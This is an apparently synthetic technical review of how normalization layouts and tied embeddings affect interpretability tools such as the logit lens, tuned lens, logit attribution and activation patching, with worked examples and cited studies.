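# How Normalization Placement and Other Architectural Choices Affect the Transfer of Interpretability Tools

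## The residual stream, normalization layouts and the tools that read them

Interpretability research on language models tries to explain how a model reaches a prediction by studying the numbers it computes between input and output. Most of its standard tools come from work on one design, the transformer OpenAI built for GPT-2 in 2019. In that design, every layer adds its result to a single running vector, and nothing rescales that vector until after the last layer.

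Many later models depart from the design by moving the operations that rescale vectors, running the same layers several times, or replacing the single running vector with several parallel ones. Tools from the GPT-2 period still run on these models and usually return reasonable-looking numbers. Whether those numbers can be interpreted as they were for GPT-2 depends on a few properties of the architecture, most of which concern the running vector and where the model normalizes it.

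### From tokens to a prediction

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. It starts from an embedding matrix, which holds a vector of d numbers for each vocabulary token. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) gives d = 4,096 and 32 layers for the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

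Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network). The attention block moves information between positions in the text. Each of its several heads takes a weighted average of the vectors at the current and earlier positions, multiplies it by its own matrices and outputs a new vector. The MLP processes each position separately, applying a matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function and then another matrix multiplication.

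Both blocks add their output to the vector that came in. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, build their whole account of the transformer on this addition. The vector at each token position, to which every block adds, is the residual stream, and the vector that one block or head adds to it is a write. With x₀ for the embedding and w₁ to wₙ for the writes, the last state of the stream is

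x_final = x₀ + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The model then applies one last normalization, the final norm, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one column per vocabulary token. This gives one score, or logit, per token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, so the logits are a sum as well, with a term for each head, each MLP block and the embedding. Ferrando and colleagues leave the final norm out of this equation, and strictly speaking it spoils the equation, because normalization is not linear. Two versions of it are in common use. LayerNorm subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ and adds a learned bias β:

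LayerNorm(v) = γ ⊙ (v − μ)/σ + β

RMSNorm drops the mean and the bias, and divides by the root mean square of the entries:

RMSNorm(v) = γ ⊙ v / rms(v), with rms(v) = √((v₁² + … + v_d²)/d)

In both, the divisor depends on the vector itself. RMSNorm therefore gives the same output for v and 10v, so the original vector's length is lost. The usual way to handle this nonlinearity, which Ferrando and colleagues also describe, is to record the divisor from the actual run and treat it as a constant. The norm is then an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed vector), and its gains can be folded into the matrix that follows.

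### Four places for the normalization

Transformers normalize inside every layer as well as at the final norm, and developers have settled on four arrangements for the norms within layers. In the table, F is an attention or MLP block and x is the residual stream.

| Layout | Update for one block | What the norm acts on | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | x ← Norm(x + F(x)) | the stream itself, after each addition | original Transformer, BERT |
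| Pre-norm | x ← x + F(Norm(x)) | the block's input | GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, DeepSeek V3 |
| Output norm | x ← x + Norm(F(x)) | the block's output, before the addition | OLMo 2, OLMo 3 |
| Peri-norm | x ← x + Norm(F(Norm(x))) | the block's input and its output | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 |

Post-norm is the oldest of the four layouts and is now rare in large language models. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) calls pre-norm the canonical architecture today. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2026) traces normalizing on both sides of a block back at least to the image generator CogView in 2021, where it was called sandwich norm, and says that Swin Transformer V2 normalized block outputs soon after. Post-norm is the only one of the four that needs no separate final norm, because its last layer already ends in one.

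The literature names normalization layouts inconsistently, especially for the OLMo models. The developers' paper, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), gives the formula h = x + RMSNorm(Attention(x)) and calls it reordered norm. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025) calls the same formula post-norm, but notes that the norm sits inside the skip connection (the path by which x bypasses the block). *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which coined the name peri-norm, counts OLMo 2 among the models that use that layout, as does *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025). The published formula has no norm on the block's input, so the peri-norm label is wrong, or at best loose. OLMo 3 inherits the OLMo 2 layout. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes its modeling as largely that of OLMo 2, and *ArchSpace* (2026) lists "reordered RMSNorm" in its OLMo 3 configuration.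 An analysis based on the word "post-norm" in a model description may correct for an operation that the model does not perform, so it is safer to read the update equation.

### A stream with two coordinates

A small example shows how each layout affects a block's write to the residual stream. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, every norm is an RMSNorm with gains of 1, and the embedding is (3, 0). The first block outputs (0, 4) and the second outputs (2, 0). In a real network, these outputs would depend on the layout because it changes the blocks' inputs. They are fixed here so that the layouts differ only in how they normalize and add them.

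In pre-norm, the residual stream goes from (3, 0) to (3, 4) to (5, 4). The final state is exactly the embedding plus the two writes, each at its original size.

In post-norm the first addition also gives (3, 4), but the model then divides by the root mean square, √(25/2) ≈ 3.54, so the stream becomes (0.85, 1.13) and the first write becomes (0, 1.13). The second addition gives (2.85, 1.13), and dividing by the new root mean square, about 2.17, leaves the stream at (1.31, 0.52). The first write is now (0, 0.52) and the second is (0.92, 0), even though the first was twice as large when the blocks produced them. The shrinkage also depends on later blocks. If the second block had output (20, 0), the first write would have ended at about (0, 0.08) without any change to the first block.

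With output norm, the stream is again a sum, but each block's output is rescaled before it is added. The block outputs (0, 4) and (2, 0) both have length √2 after normalization, so the stream ends at (4.41, 1.41). This is an exact sum of the writes if "write" means the normalized vector that the model adds. Summing the raw block outputs gives (5, 4) instead. Peri-norm gives the same result for the same block outputs.

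Real models behave as the arithmetic predicts. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) checked Llama 3.1, a pre-norm model, and found that the separate contributions of the attention heads reproduce their joint contribution with a ratio of 1.0008. Post-norm models also permit a split, but only after the model has run on a given input. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) derives what it calls a distributive law, which states that LayerNorm applied to a sum equals a sum of separately rescaled terms plus the bias, as long as every term uses the divisor of the whole sum. This law divides the 1.31 above into 0.39 from the embedding and 0.92 from the second write. These shares are correct only for that run, because the divisors change with every input.

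Rescaling the residual stream is harmless when the factor is constant. The feed-forward update in *Limite 1B* (2026), a small pre-norm model, is x ← λx + λ′m, where m is the block's output and λ and λ′ are scalars learned for each layer. An early write reaches the end multiplied by all the later λs, which are the same for every input and can be read from the weights. In post-norm models, the scaling factors depend on the input, so an analyst can't read them from the weights.

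*Gradient Boosting within a Single Attention Layer* (Sargolzaei, 2026) tests a modified attention layer that makes a first estimate and then adds a correction, with a learned gate that sets the size of the correction for each coordinate. The layer lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 6.0% under pre-norm but raised it by 9.6% under post-norm. A plain model widened to the same number of parameters improved in both layouts, so it is unlikely that post-norm models simply could not benefit from extra parameters. Sargolzaei attributes the post-norm result to the normalization, which rescales each correction by a factor that depends on the data and mixes the coordinates, so the gate no longer controls what is added. The models were small and trained on 10 million tokens.

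### Why pre-norm won, and what it does to the size of the stream

Developers adopted pre-norm because post-norm models are difficult to train, not because of interpretability. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) showed mathematically that in a freshly initialized post-norm transformer, the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, are large near the output. A normal learning rate then makes training unstable, so practitioners had to start with a tiny rate and raise it over thousands of steps, which is called warm-up. On a German–English translation task, a post-norm model trained with the Adam optimizer scored 8.45 BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, without warm-up and about 34 with it. With 500 steps of warm-up, raising the peak learning rate from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered the score from 31.16 to 2.77.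 Pre-norm models had well-behaved gradients from the start and trained without warm-up on every task tested.

Let J_F be the derivative of the block and J_N that of the norm. The derivative of the whole update is I + J_F·J_N for pre-norm and J_N·(I + J_F) for post-norm, where the identity matrix I represents the path along the stream that skips the block. In pre-norm, I is a separate term, so a signal can cross the whole network without going through any norm, whereas in post-norm every path goes through all of them. Everett uses these expressions to study how many independent directions the gradient keeps with depth. The number collapses towards zero in post-norm networks at initialization but levels off in pre-norm networks, and output norm behaves much like pre-norm. Her networks contain only feed-forward blocks, which limits the result somewhat, though she also checks parts of the argument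 on GPT-2.

As late as 2019, a study found post-norm better than pre-norm for translation between languages with plenty of data, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Small-Scale Experiments*, compared the two again using hundreds of small models of 4 to 134 million parameters. Pre-norm did better across the range of sizes they trained, and post-norm was harder to tune at every step. Under one of their two extrapolation methods, post-norm overtakes pre-norm at larger sizes, but they consider such extrapolations unreliable and recommend pre-norm.

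Pre-norm also has a drawback, since nothing holds the stream to a fixed size. At initialization, each block adds a vector of roughly constant length, nearly at right angles to the stream, so the stream's length grows as the square root of depth. After training, the growth in GPT2-XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, is closer to exponential, at about 4.5% per layer at most positions through most of the network. Compounded over all 48 layers, that rate would multiply the stream's length by about 8.3. Kim and colleagues saw the same change from slow to exponential growth while training a 1.5-billion-parameter pre-norm model, well within its first 6.3 billion tokens.

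It is not fully clear why training produces exponential growth. A plausible reason is that a pre-norm block receives the stream only after normalization, so its input does not directly include the stream's length. This makes it hard for the block to erase older content by outputting its exact negative. Adding new content at a slightly larger scale is easier, and the final norm then shrinks the old content relative to the new, which would work as a crude form of forgetting. In GPT2-XL, a write as long as the whole stream near the start is only about an eighth as long as the stream at the end. For the same reason, a vector of fixed length that an experimenter adds to the stream disturbs an early layer much more than a late one.

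Growth can also be very uneven across coordinates. Trained pre-norm models often have massive activations, which are values in a few coordinates of the stream that are far larger than the rest. These values persist from layer to layer because nothing rescales the stream.

The newer layouts are designed to keep the open path while limiting the growth. Kim and colleagues argue that the stream's variance grows roughly linearly under peri-norm, because if every write has a fixed size, each block adds about the same amount of variance. Kan and colleagues prove a slightly looser bound, with at most linear growth in the size of the entries and quadratic growth in their variance, since writes may point the same way and reinforce each other. Their upper bound for pre-norm, with the usual penalty on large weights during training, is exponential, though a given model can stay well below it.

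Peri-norm also did better in training. Kim and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 30 billion tokens, with five random seeds each. At 1.5 billion parameters, the average benchmark score was 45.5 for post-norm, 53.7 for pre-norm and 56.6 for peri-norm. The evidence for output norm is weaker. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that a measure of sudden jumps in the gradient fell from 0.108 to 0.069, but the developers had moved the norm and added QK-norm at the same time. QK-norm also normalizes the queries and keys from which attention computes its weights. As Raschka points out, the result does not show how much the norm's position contributed. The two changes may well belong together, since *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) warns that normalizing after the block without QK-norm can make training diverge.

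These are sound engineering reasons, and they suggest that the layout of future models will keep changing for reasons unrelated to the interpretability of the residual stream.

### The tools

We can use the small example to define the tools if we add a vocabulary of two tokens. Token A has the unembedding column (1, 0) and token B has (0, 1). We use the pre-norm version, whose stream went from (3, 0) to (3, 4) to (5, 4).

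**The logit lens** applies the model's own final norm and unembedding to an intermediate state x_ℓ of the stream, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

LogitLens(x_ℓ) = Norm_final(x_ℓ) · W_U

After the first write, this gives a logit of 0.85 for A and 1.13 for B. After the second, it gives 1.10 for A and 0.88 for B, which is the model's actual output. The lens therefore ranks B first halfway through the model and A first after the last block. On a real model, the lens produces a table that ranks the vocabulary at every layer, and researchers read it as showing how the prediction develops through the network.

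**The tuned lens** inserts a trained affine map between the intermediate state and the final norm, a separate one for each layer:

TunedLens(x_ℓ) = Norm_final(A_ℓ · x_ℓ + b_ℓ) · W_U

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The map can correct for layers that encode the same content in different directions. It also makes the readout depend on trained parameters that are not part of the model.

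**Direct logit attribution** divides a token's final logit among the blocks or heads. Ferrando and colleagues define the contribution of a component c to token w as its write times the token's unembedding column:

DLA(c, w) = f_c(x) · W_U[:, w]

In a model with a final norm, the write must first go through that norm, using the divisor recorded from the full run. In the example, the divisor is rms(5, 4) ≈ 4.53. The embedding contributes 0.66 to A and the second write contributes 0.44, which add up to A's actual logit of 1.10. The first write contributes 0.88 to B. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the softmax output, so a single logit has no absolute meaning, and researchers usually attribute the difference between two tokens' logits instead.

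**Activation patching** is an experiment on the running model, where the lenses and attribution only read it. The researcher runs the model on one input and saves an activation h̃, runs it on a second input, puts h̃ in place of the activation that component c would have produced, and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, where do(·) marks the replacement, the effect is

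Patch(c) = diff( f(x), f(x | do(f_c(x) = h̃)) )

The function diff is often the change in the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer. For example, a patch from "Paris is in" into "Rome is in" switches the prediction from Italy to France. The replacement can also be an average over many inputs, a vector of zeros or a noisy version of the original, though zeros and noise can push the model into states it never reaches in normal use. Later components sometimes compensate for a patch, which makes the patched component look less important than it is.

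Suppose a patch in the example replaces the first write, (0, 4), with (0, 1). The stream then ends at (5, 1), and A's lead over B grows from 0.22 to 1.11. Direct attribution, which keeps the divisor fixed, would have given a lead of only 0.88. The results differ because the shorter stream has a smaller divisor in the final norm, which raises A's logit even though no write towards A has changed. Attribution patching is a variant that takes less compute because it avoids a separate run for every component. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation, which gives estimates of all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Because the estimates are linear approximations, they can miss effects where the model responds nonlinearly.

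**Probes** are small classifiers that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the model's activations. A typical linear probe computes

p(property) = sigmoid(u · x_ℓ + b)

where u is a learned direction and b a learned offset. To find out whether layer ℓ encodes sentiment, a researcher collects the states for positive and negative sentences, trains u and b on some of them and measures accuracy on the others. High accuracy shows that the information is present. Whether the model uses it is a separate question, and part of the accuracy may come from the probe learning the task by itself, which is why careful studies also train the probe on randomized labels for comparison.

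### What the tools take for granted

Four properties of the GPT-2 design stand behind these procedures. Each tool depends on some of them.

| Tool | Writes add up | Layers share coordinates | Final norm and unembedding can read earlier states | One vector per position holds the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Tuned lens | no | no | after the trained map | yes |
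| Direct logit attribution | yes | no | no | at the last layer |
| Activation patching | only for single paths | only for patches between layers | no | for patches of the whole stream |
| Probes | no | only for one probe across layers | no | for negative results |

Direct logit attribution requires the residual stream to be a sum of the components' writes. Pre-norm guarantees this, as do output norm and peri-norm if the analyst uses the vectors that the model actually adds. Post-norm offers only the after-the-fact split described above. Ordinary patching does not need this property, because the model recomputes everything downstream. Path patching needs it because it changes what one component sends to one other component, so the receiver's input must be a sum from which the analyst can remove a single term.

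Layers share coordinates if a given direction in the stream represents the same thing in layer 5 as in layer 40. No layout guarantees this, but pre-norm makes it likely near the output. Each block's write becomes small compared with the growing stream, so late blocks change the state only slightly, and a state a few layers from the end already resembles the final one. Everett notes that developers can remove single deep layers from trained pre-norm models with little loss. The argument weakens with distance from the output and gives almost no support for shared coordinates in early layers, which is why researchers developed the tuned lens. Direct logit attribution avoids the problem in a pre-norm model because an early write reaches the last layer unchanged and the unembedding applies to it there.

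Even when the directions agree, the final norm and the unembedding may fit an earlier state poorly, because training applied them only to the last one. The final norm's gains suit the typical sizes of the final coordinates. A massive activation that appears in the middle of the network and disappears by the end would inflate the norm's divisor at the middle layers and shrink all the other coordinates towards zero. The logit lens would then show a flat distribution, which a reader could easily mistake for uncertainty in the model's prediction.

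In a standard transformer, the residual streams hold everything that passes from one layer to the next. Attention also reads from earlier positions, but the information it reads is computed from the streams at those positions. Replacing the whole vector at one position therefore replaces everything the model holds at that position and depth. Similarly, if a well-trained probe can't detect some information in the vector, that is at least some evidence that the model doesn't hold it there. Neither conclusion follows in a model that carries a second vector or a memory outside the stream.

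The four properties also differ in how easy their failures are to detect. Additivity can be tested directly, because the contributions in a direct logit attribution must sum to the logit the model produced, and anyone who computes the sum is unlikely to miss a large discrepancy. The logit lens has no such test at intermediate layers. Softmax turns any vector into probabilities, so the lens always produces a most likely token, and there is no true intermediate prediction to compare it with.

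## The logit lens and the tuned lens on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT*, a blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2020). The post applied the model's output step to the states between layers in a single model, the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 coordinates. A paper on BERT had introduced essentially the same technique a few months earlier, but later work usually cites the post.

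Most of these intermediate readings made sense, although training does not require them to. The first few layers sometimes gave nonsense, the next layers gave words of the right type, and the guesses then improved. By the middle of the network, the model's eventual output token usually ranked near the top. For example, on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper, after the words "We train GPT-3, an aut", earlier layers favored "oreceptor", which completes a real word, and later layers favored the correct "oregressive".

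The readings almost never resembled the input. After one layer, the state already looked more like the final output than the input token. nostalgebraist later qualified this by noting that the input token often still ranked in the hundreds or low thousands out of about 50,000, and that a rare word the model would need to copy later, such as "plasma", ranked noticeably higher.

The post gives two reasons why the logit lens might work. Every block adds to the residual stream, so content stays in the same coordinates by default. Training also penalizes large weights, which favors many small changes over a few big ones. These are only tendencies, and nostalgebraist points out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still make exactly the same predictions, in which case the lens would return gibberish.

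### Where the logit lens failed

In May 2021 nostalgebraist added a notebook that tried the lens on other models, including GPT-Neo, an open alternative to GPT-3 from the research group EleutherAI. According to a commenter in *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the lens returned extremely unlikely tokens at every layer before the last, and did only a little better on the larger versions. The notebook also tried a variant that keeps the last layer F_L and skips only the layers before it:

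LogitLens_ext(x_ℓ) = Norm_final(x_ℓ + F_L(x_ℓ)) · W_U

A participant in the discussion thought that this fixed the problem and suggested that GPT-Neo's last layer is effectively part of its unembedding. But *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) calls it only partly successful. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

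Belrose and colleagues found similar trouble in BLOOM, a multilingual model, and in OPT-125M, the smallest of Meta's OPT models. In more than half of the layers of both models, the lens's top token was often the input token. This is the reverse of the GPT-2 result, and it is easier to misread than GPT-Neo's gibberish. A state can lie close to the embedding of the input and still carry a prediction in other directions that the lens would not show. These tables alone therefore don't establish that BLOOM preserves each word through most of its layers and starts predicting late.

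All of these models are pre-norm except OPT-350M, which Belrose and colleagues left out of their comparison because they define both lenses for pre-norm transformers. Normalization placement therefore cannot explain why the logit lens fails on some of the pre-norm models, since it works on GPT-2, which has the same layout. Layer outputs still add up in GPT-Neo's residual stream, as they do in GPT-2's. But pre-norm does not guarantee that layers share coordinates or that the final norm and unembedding can decode earlier states, so these are the two properties in doubt.

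### Possible causes

Belrose and colleagues mainly blame drift, meaning that different layers represent the same content in different directions. They measured it in Pythia 12B by computing the covariance matrix of each layer's states, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together, and comparing the matrices across layers. Two coordinates with very high variance, which first appear at layer 4, dominated the comparison. After the researchers removed these, the matrices grew steadily less alike as the distance between layers increased, often with a sharp change at the final layer.

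Measurements therefore show drift, at least in Pythia. It is less certain that drift caused the failures in GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT, because establishing that would require showing that these models drift more than GPT-2 does. The two high-variance coordinates are another possible cause, because they are massive activations, which can distort the final norm's divisor as described earlier.

GPT-Neo's embeddings also share a large common component. Participants in the *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo* discussion found that the embedding vectors of the 125-million-parameter version have an average length of 11.4, and that their mean vector has a length of 11. Each embedding is thus a shared vector m plus an individual part e_v with a length of about 3. Two random embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.93 (another participant got 0.96), compared with 0.225 in GPT-2 small. Subtracting m lowers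 GPT-Neo's average to 0.0024.

A short calculation shows how this could disturb the lens. Hugging Face's *GPT-Neo* documentation lists the embeddings as tied, so m is part of every unembedding column too. Ignoring the final norm, a state h gives token v the logit

h · (m + e_v) = h · m + h · e_v

The first term is the same for every token, so softmax cancels it, and the offset in the unembedding doesn't change the probabilities. The offset in the stream does change them. An early state still contains the m from its embedding, which adds m · e_v to the logit of each token v. This amount differs between tokens but not between inputs. Since m is almost four times as long as the individual parts, it could easily push the same few tokens to the top whatever the text. One participant saw this in the simplest case, when they applied the unembedding directly to the input embeddings. With GPT-2 it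 nearly always returned the input token, but with GPT-Neo it always returned the token with the longest vector.

The effect should weaken as later layers cancel m or outgrow it, which would fit a lens that recovers only near the end. This is a guess, because the participants measured the offset but did not test whether it breaks the lens. They could have tested this easily by subtracting m from each intermediate state and running the lens again. They also measured the offset in only one small GPT-Neo model, so it is not evidence about BLOOM or OPT. Tying the embeddings alone does not explain the difference, because GPT-2 ties them too.

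A third candidate is the final LayerNorm's bias β. The lens includes it at every layer, so it adds the fixed vector β · W_U to the logits regardless of the hidden state. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi et al., 2023) found that in GPT-2 small this vector closely follows word frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Deleting β raised the divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies in its training data from 0.14 to 0.83 in GPT-2 small and to 0.34 in GPT-2 medium, but only to 0.17 in the two largest versions.

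On a small GPT-2, the lens has a measured, built-in preference for common words, which a reader could mistake for the model's first guess. This preference does not explain well why the lens failed on GPT-Neo, where it returned very unlikely tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues also studied only GPT-2 and BERT, and the lens works on GPT-2. Models with RMSNorm, such as Llama, have no β, so they cannot have this particular bias.

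The remaining suggestion concerns dropout, a training technique that sets random activations to zero so that the network does not rely too much on any one of them. A participant in the discussion recalled that EleutherAI had trained GPT-Neo without it, and Hugging Face does list default dropout rates of 0.0 for the main network. Another participant found that attention heads still compensate for each other in a model trained without dropout, though apparently less. No one tested how dropout affects the lens, which would require comparing two models that differ only in dropout.

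### How the tuned lens works

Belrose and colleagues could design a fix without settling the cause. Their starting point was that the logit lens leaves out everything the layers after ℓ add, in effect setting it to zero. If those layers add roughly the same vector for every input, the output step has been trained with that vector present, and a state without it differs from the states it was trained on. The tuned lens uses an affine map, which they call a translator. Its constant b_ℓ stands in for the missing vector, and its matrix A_ℓ converts the coordinates of layer ℓ into those of the final layer.

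The translator starts as the identity, so at first the tuned lens is simply the logit lens. Training then reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution q, averaged over many tokens:

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) · log₂( p(v) / q(v) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows when q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under p. The target is the model's own prediction, even when it is wrong, rather than the actual next token. A translator therefore can't reduce its loss by predicting the text better than the model does.

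Training a full set of translators takes under an hour on eight GPUs. It runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. For the largest GPT-2, each matrix A_ℓ has 2.6 million entries, whereas a new unembedding for that layer would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that new unembeddings also needed much more training and often ended up worse.

To check the result, they measured bias as well as perplexity. They averaged the lens's distribution and the model's final distribution over all positions in a large sample of text, then took the KL divergence between the two averages. Random errors on individual tokens mostly cancel out in the averages, leaving any systematic preference for some tokens. For example, with a vocabulary of two tokens, if the model gives each token 50% on average and the lens gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.74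 bits.

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers, even in the variant that keeps the last layer. By comparison, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. Belrose and colleagues argue that such a large bias rules out interpreting the layers as beliefs that the model updates on new evidence. An observer should not be able to predict the direction in which a rational agent's beliefs will move, but here one could predict at every layer which tokens would later gain probability.

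| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | works reasonably well | lower perplexity |
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | nothing interpretable before layer 21; bias of 4 to 5 bits | interpretable much earlier; far lower bias |
| BLOOM 560M | often returns the input token | much lower perplexity, with or without the last layer |
| OPT-125M | often returns the input token | lower perplexity |
| Pythia, GPT-NeoX-20B | higher perplexity, less consistent between models | lower perplexity at every layer |

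The translators also carry over to related models. On Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, the loss of a lens trained on LLaMA was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens's readings across all layers of Pythia 12B to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a model. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, and better than with the logit lens on most of them. But a simpler method, which measures only how unusual the middle layer's state is, did just as well on those five tasks and was clearly worse than the tuned lens on only one of the nine.

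### Does the lens read the prediction or compute it?

Because the tuned lens uses a trained map, it might, like a probe, find information that the model never uses, or compute the answer itself. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) explain in *Overthinking the Truth* that the plain logit lens is less open to this objection because, when it finds the right answer in a layer, the answer lies along a direction from which the model itself later decodes. This is a stronger result than a probe's success. They place the tuned lens between probes and the logit lens in this respect.

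Belrose and colleagues answer partly with the choice of training target and partly with two causal tests. In the first test, they search for the direction in the stream whose erasure changes the lens's output most, then repeat the search among directions at right angles to those already found. They erase a direction by replacing the state's component along it with that component's average over the data. Then they erase the same directions inside the running model and measure how much its final output changes.

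At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions' effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. If the lens were using information that the model ignores, one would expect some directions to have a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model, but none did.

The second test checks whether the lens's probabilities and the model's change in the same way. The researchers replaced the values along the ten most important directions at a layer with values from a different text, then compared the two changes. In Pythia 160M, the tuned lens's changes matched the model's more closely than the logit lens's did at every layer, and agreement improved with depth.

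These tests address the concern about unused information well, but only for Pythia, where the logit lens had not broken down. They are less convincing about timing. Suppose a model represents "Paris" at layer 5 and retrieves "France" at layer 20. Training rewards a translator at layer 5 for turning the Paris direction straight into "France", because that matches the final output. If a researcher then erases the Paris direction, "France" becomes less likely in both the lens and the model, so the lens passes the test even though the model had not retrieved "France" at layer 5.

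*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) used the tuned lens to argue that language models start with a statistical guess and then refine it. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the lens's top tokens were among the ten most common tokens in Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. The logit lens instead ranks mostly rare tokens highest in the same early layers.

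To check whether the lens's training had produced this pattern, Gupta and colleagues trained a lens in which the token "the" counted for a thousandth of its normal weight in the loss. "The" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers, so they concluded that the pattern is in the model's states.

That conclusion seems too strong. When a translator can extract little from a state, it does best by outputting the model's average prediction, which favors common tokens, and the constant b_ℓ can produce much of that prediction by itself. Reducing the weight of one common token leaves the others in place. If the output space has a direction that raises common words together, as Kobayashi and colleagues found in GPT-2, a translator that learns to raise "of" and "and" will raise "the" too. Training a lens on states shuffled between positions would show how much of the pattern appears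 when the state carries no information about the text.

Their evidence for the middle layers is better, because part of it does not depend on the lens. They took a hidden state from a prompt that asks for "positive" or "negative" and patched it into a multiple-choice question. When they patched an early layer, the model still answered with a letter from A to D, but beyond a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". The tuned lens predicted the depth of this switch well for GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B. It did not for Llama3-8B, where words that were not among the options, such as "neutral", ranked near the top.

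### How researchers use the lenses now

The logit lens failures of 2021 to 2023 occurred in models that few people still study, and the tuned lens largely fixed those failures. Belrose and colleagues used it to repeat an experiment by Halawi and colleagues on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens failed. Researchers still use both lenses. A later method, the Jacobian lens, derives its map from the model's derivatives instead of training one.

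Which lens is better depends on the type of question. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used both lenses to choose the layer at which to add a steering vector, which pushes a model's output towards a chosen answer. For each of five types of question on Gemma-2-2B, it took the layer where each lens read the right answer most often and compared the effect of steering there with the effect at the best layer. Steering at the logit lens's layer achieved at least 99.7% of the best effect on four types and almost none on the fifth, geography. The tuned lens's layer was the best one for geography, but steering at its layer achieved 88% of the best effect on one of the other types and 47% or less on the remaining three.

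Billa's explanation is that a steering vector has to pass through the model's own output step, which the logit lens applies directly, while the tuned lens's translator is not part of the model. Billa prefers the tuned lens for finding out when a concept first appears, because it detects the concept two to five layers earlier.

Another of Billa's results is probably an error. At the last layer of a small Qwen model, the logit lens's accuracy on geography fell to 0.002, while the tuned lens's accuracy was 0.576. The logit lens at the last layer is the model's own output step and must give the model's own answers, so the cause can't be a mismatch between the final norm and the state, as Billa claims. A coding mistake is more likely, such as applying the final norm to a state that the software had already normalized.

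*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) shows how to catch this kind of mistake. It uses the logit lens to study why a model sometimes says a word it was told to avoid, tracking the word's probability through 28 layers. The probability stays near zero up to layer 21, after which it differs between successful and failed attempts. The analysis applies the final norm exactly once and confirms for every prompt that the last layer's reading equals the model's real output. This check takes almost no extra compute, but it cannot show whether the readings at earlier layers are meaningful.

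For those layers, comparing the two lenses is a reasonable precaution. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when open models can help explain closed ones, reran its logit lens analysis with tuned lenses on the same 100 prompts. *LLM Microscope* (2025) also uses both lenses, to study whether a model's internals indicate that its answer is correct. Its logit lens formula multiplies the state by the unembedding without applying the final norm. Papers that report "logit lens" results may therefore have computed different things, and the difference can be large in a model whose final norm has very uneven gains.

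## Tied and untied embeddings in OLMo-1B, Pythia and Qwen3

Tied embeddings can't explain GPT-Neo's trouble with the logit lens, but tying may still affect what a lens shows at a model's early layers. The most direct comparison of tied and untied models found that tying hurts, although there is a simple reason to expect it to help.

### What tying could do for the logit lens

A tied model uses the same vector to embed a token and to score it as an output. An early residual-stream state is still close to an embedding, so in a tied model it is also close to an unembedding column. In an untied model, a token's embedding need not point in a similar direction to its unembedding column. By this argument, early states should be easier to read with the logit lens in tied models.

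However, the lens is supposed to show the next token, and as *interpreting GPT* notes, a model's outputs run one position ahead of its inputs. The shared geometry makes the current token readable instead. If we ignore the final norm, the lens applied to the embedding of token t gives token v the logit

e_t · e_v

This product stays the same when t and v are swapped. If "York" gets a high logit after "New", then "New" gets the same logit after "York", so the embeddings of a tied model can't encode word order by themselves. An untied model doesn't have this restriction because it multiplies e_t by a separate output vector. BLOOM and OPT-125M both tie their embeddings, which may be part of the reason the lens so often returned the input token in those models, but it can't be the whole reason because GPT-2 also ties its embeddings.

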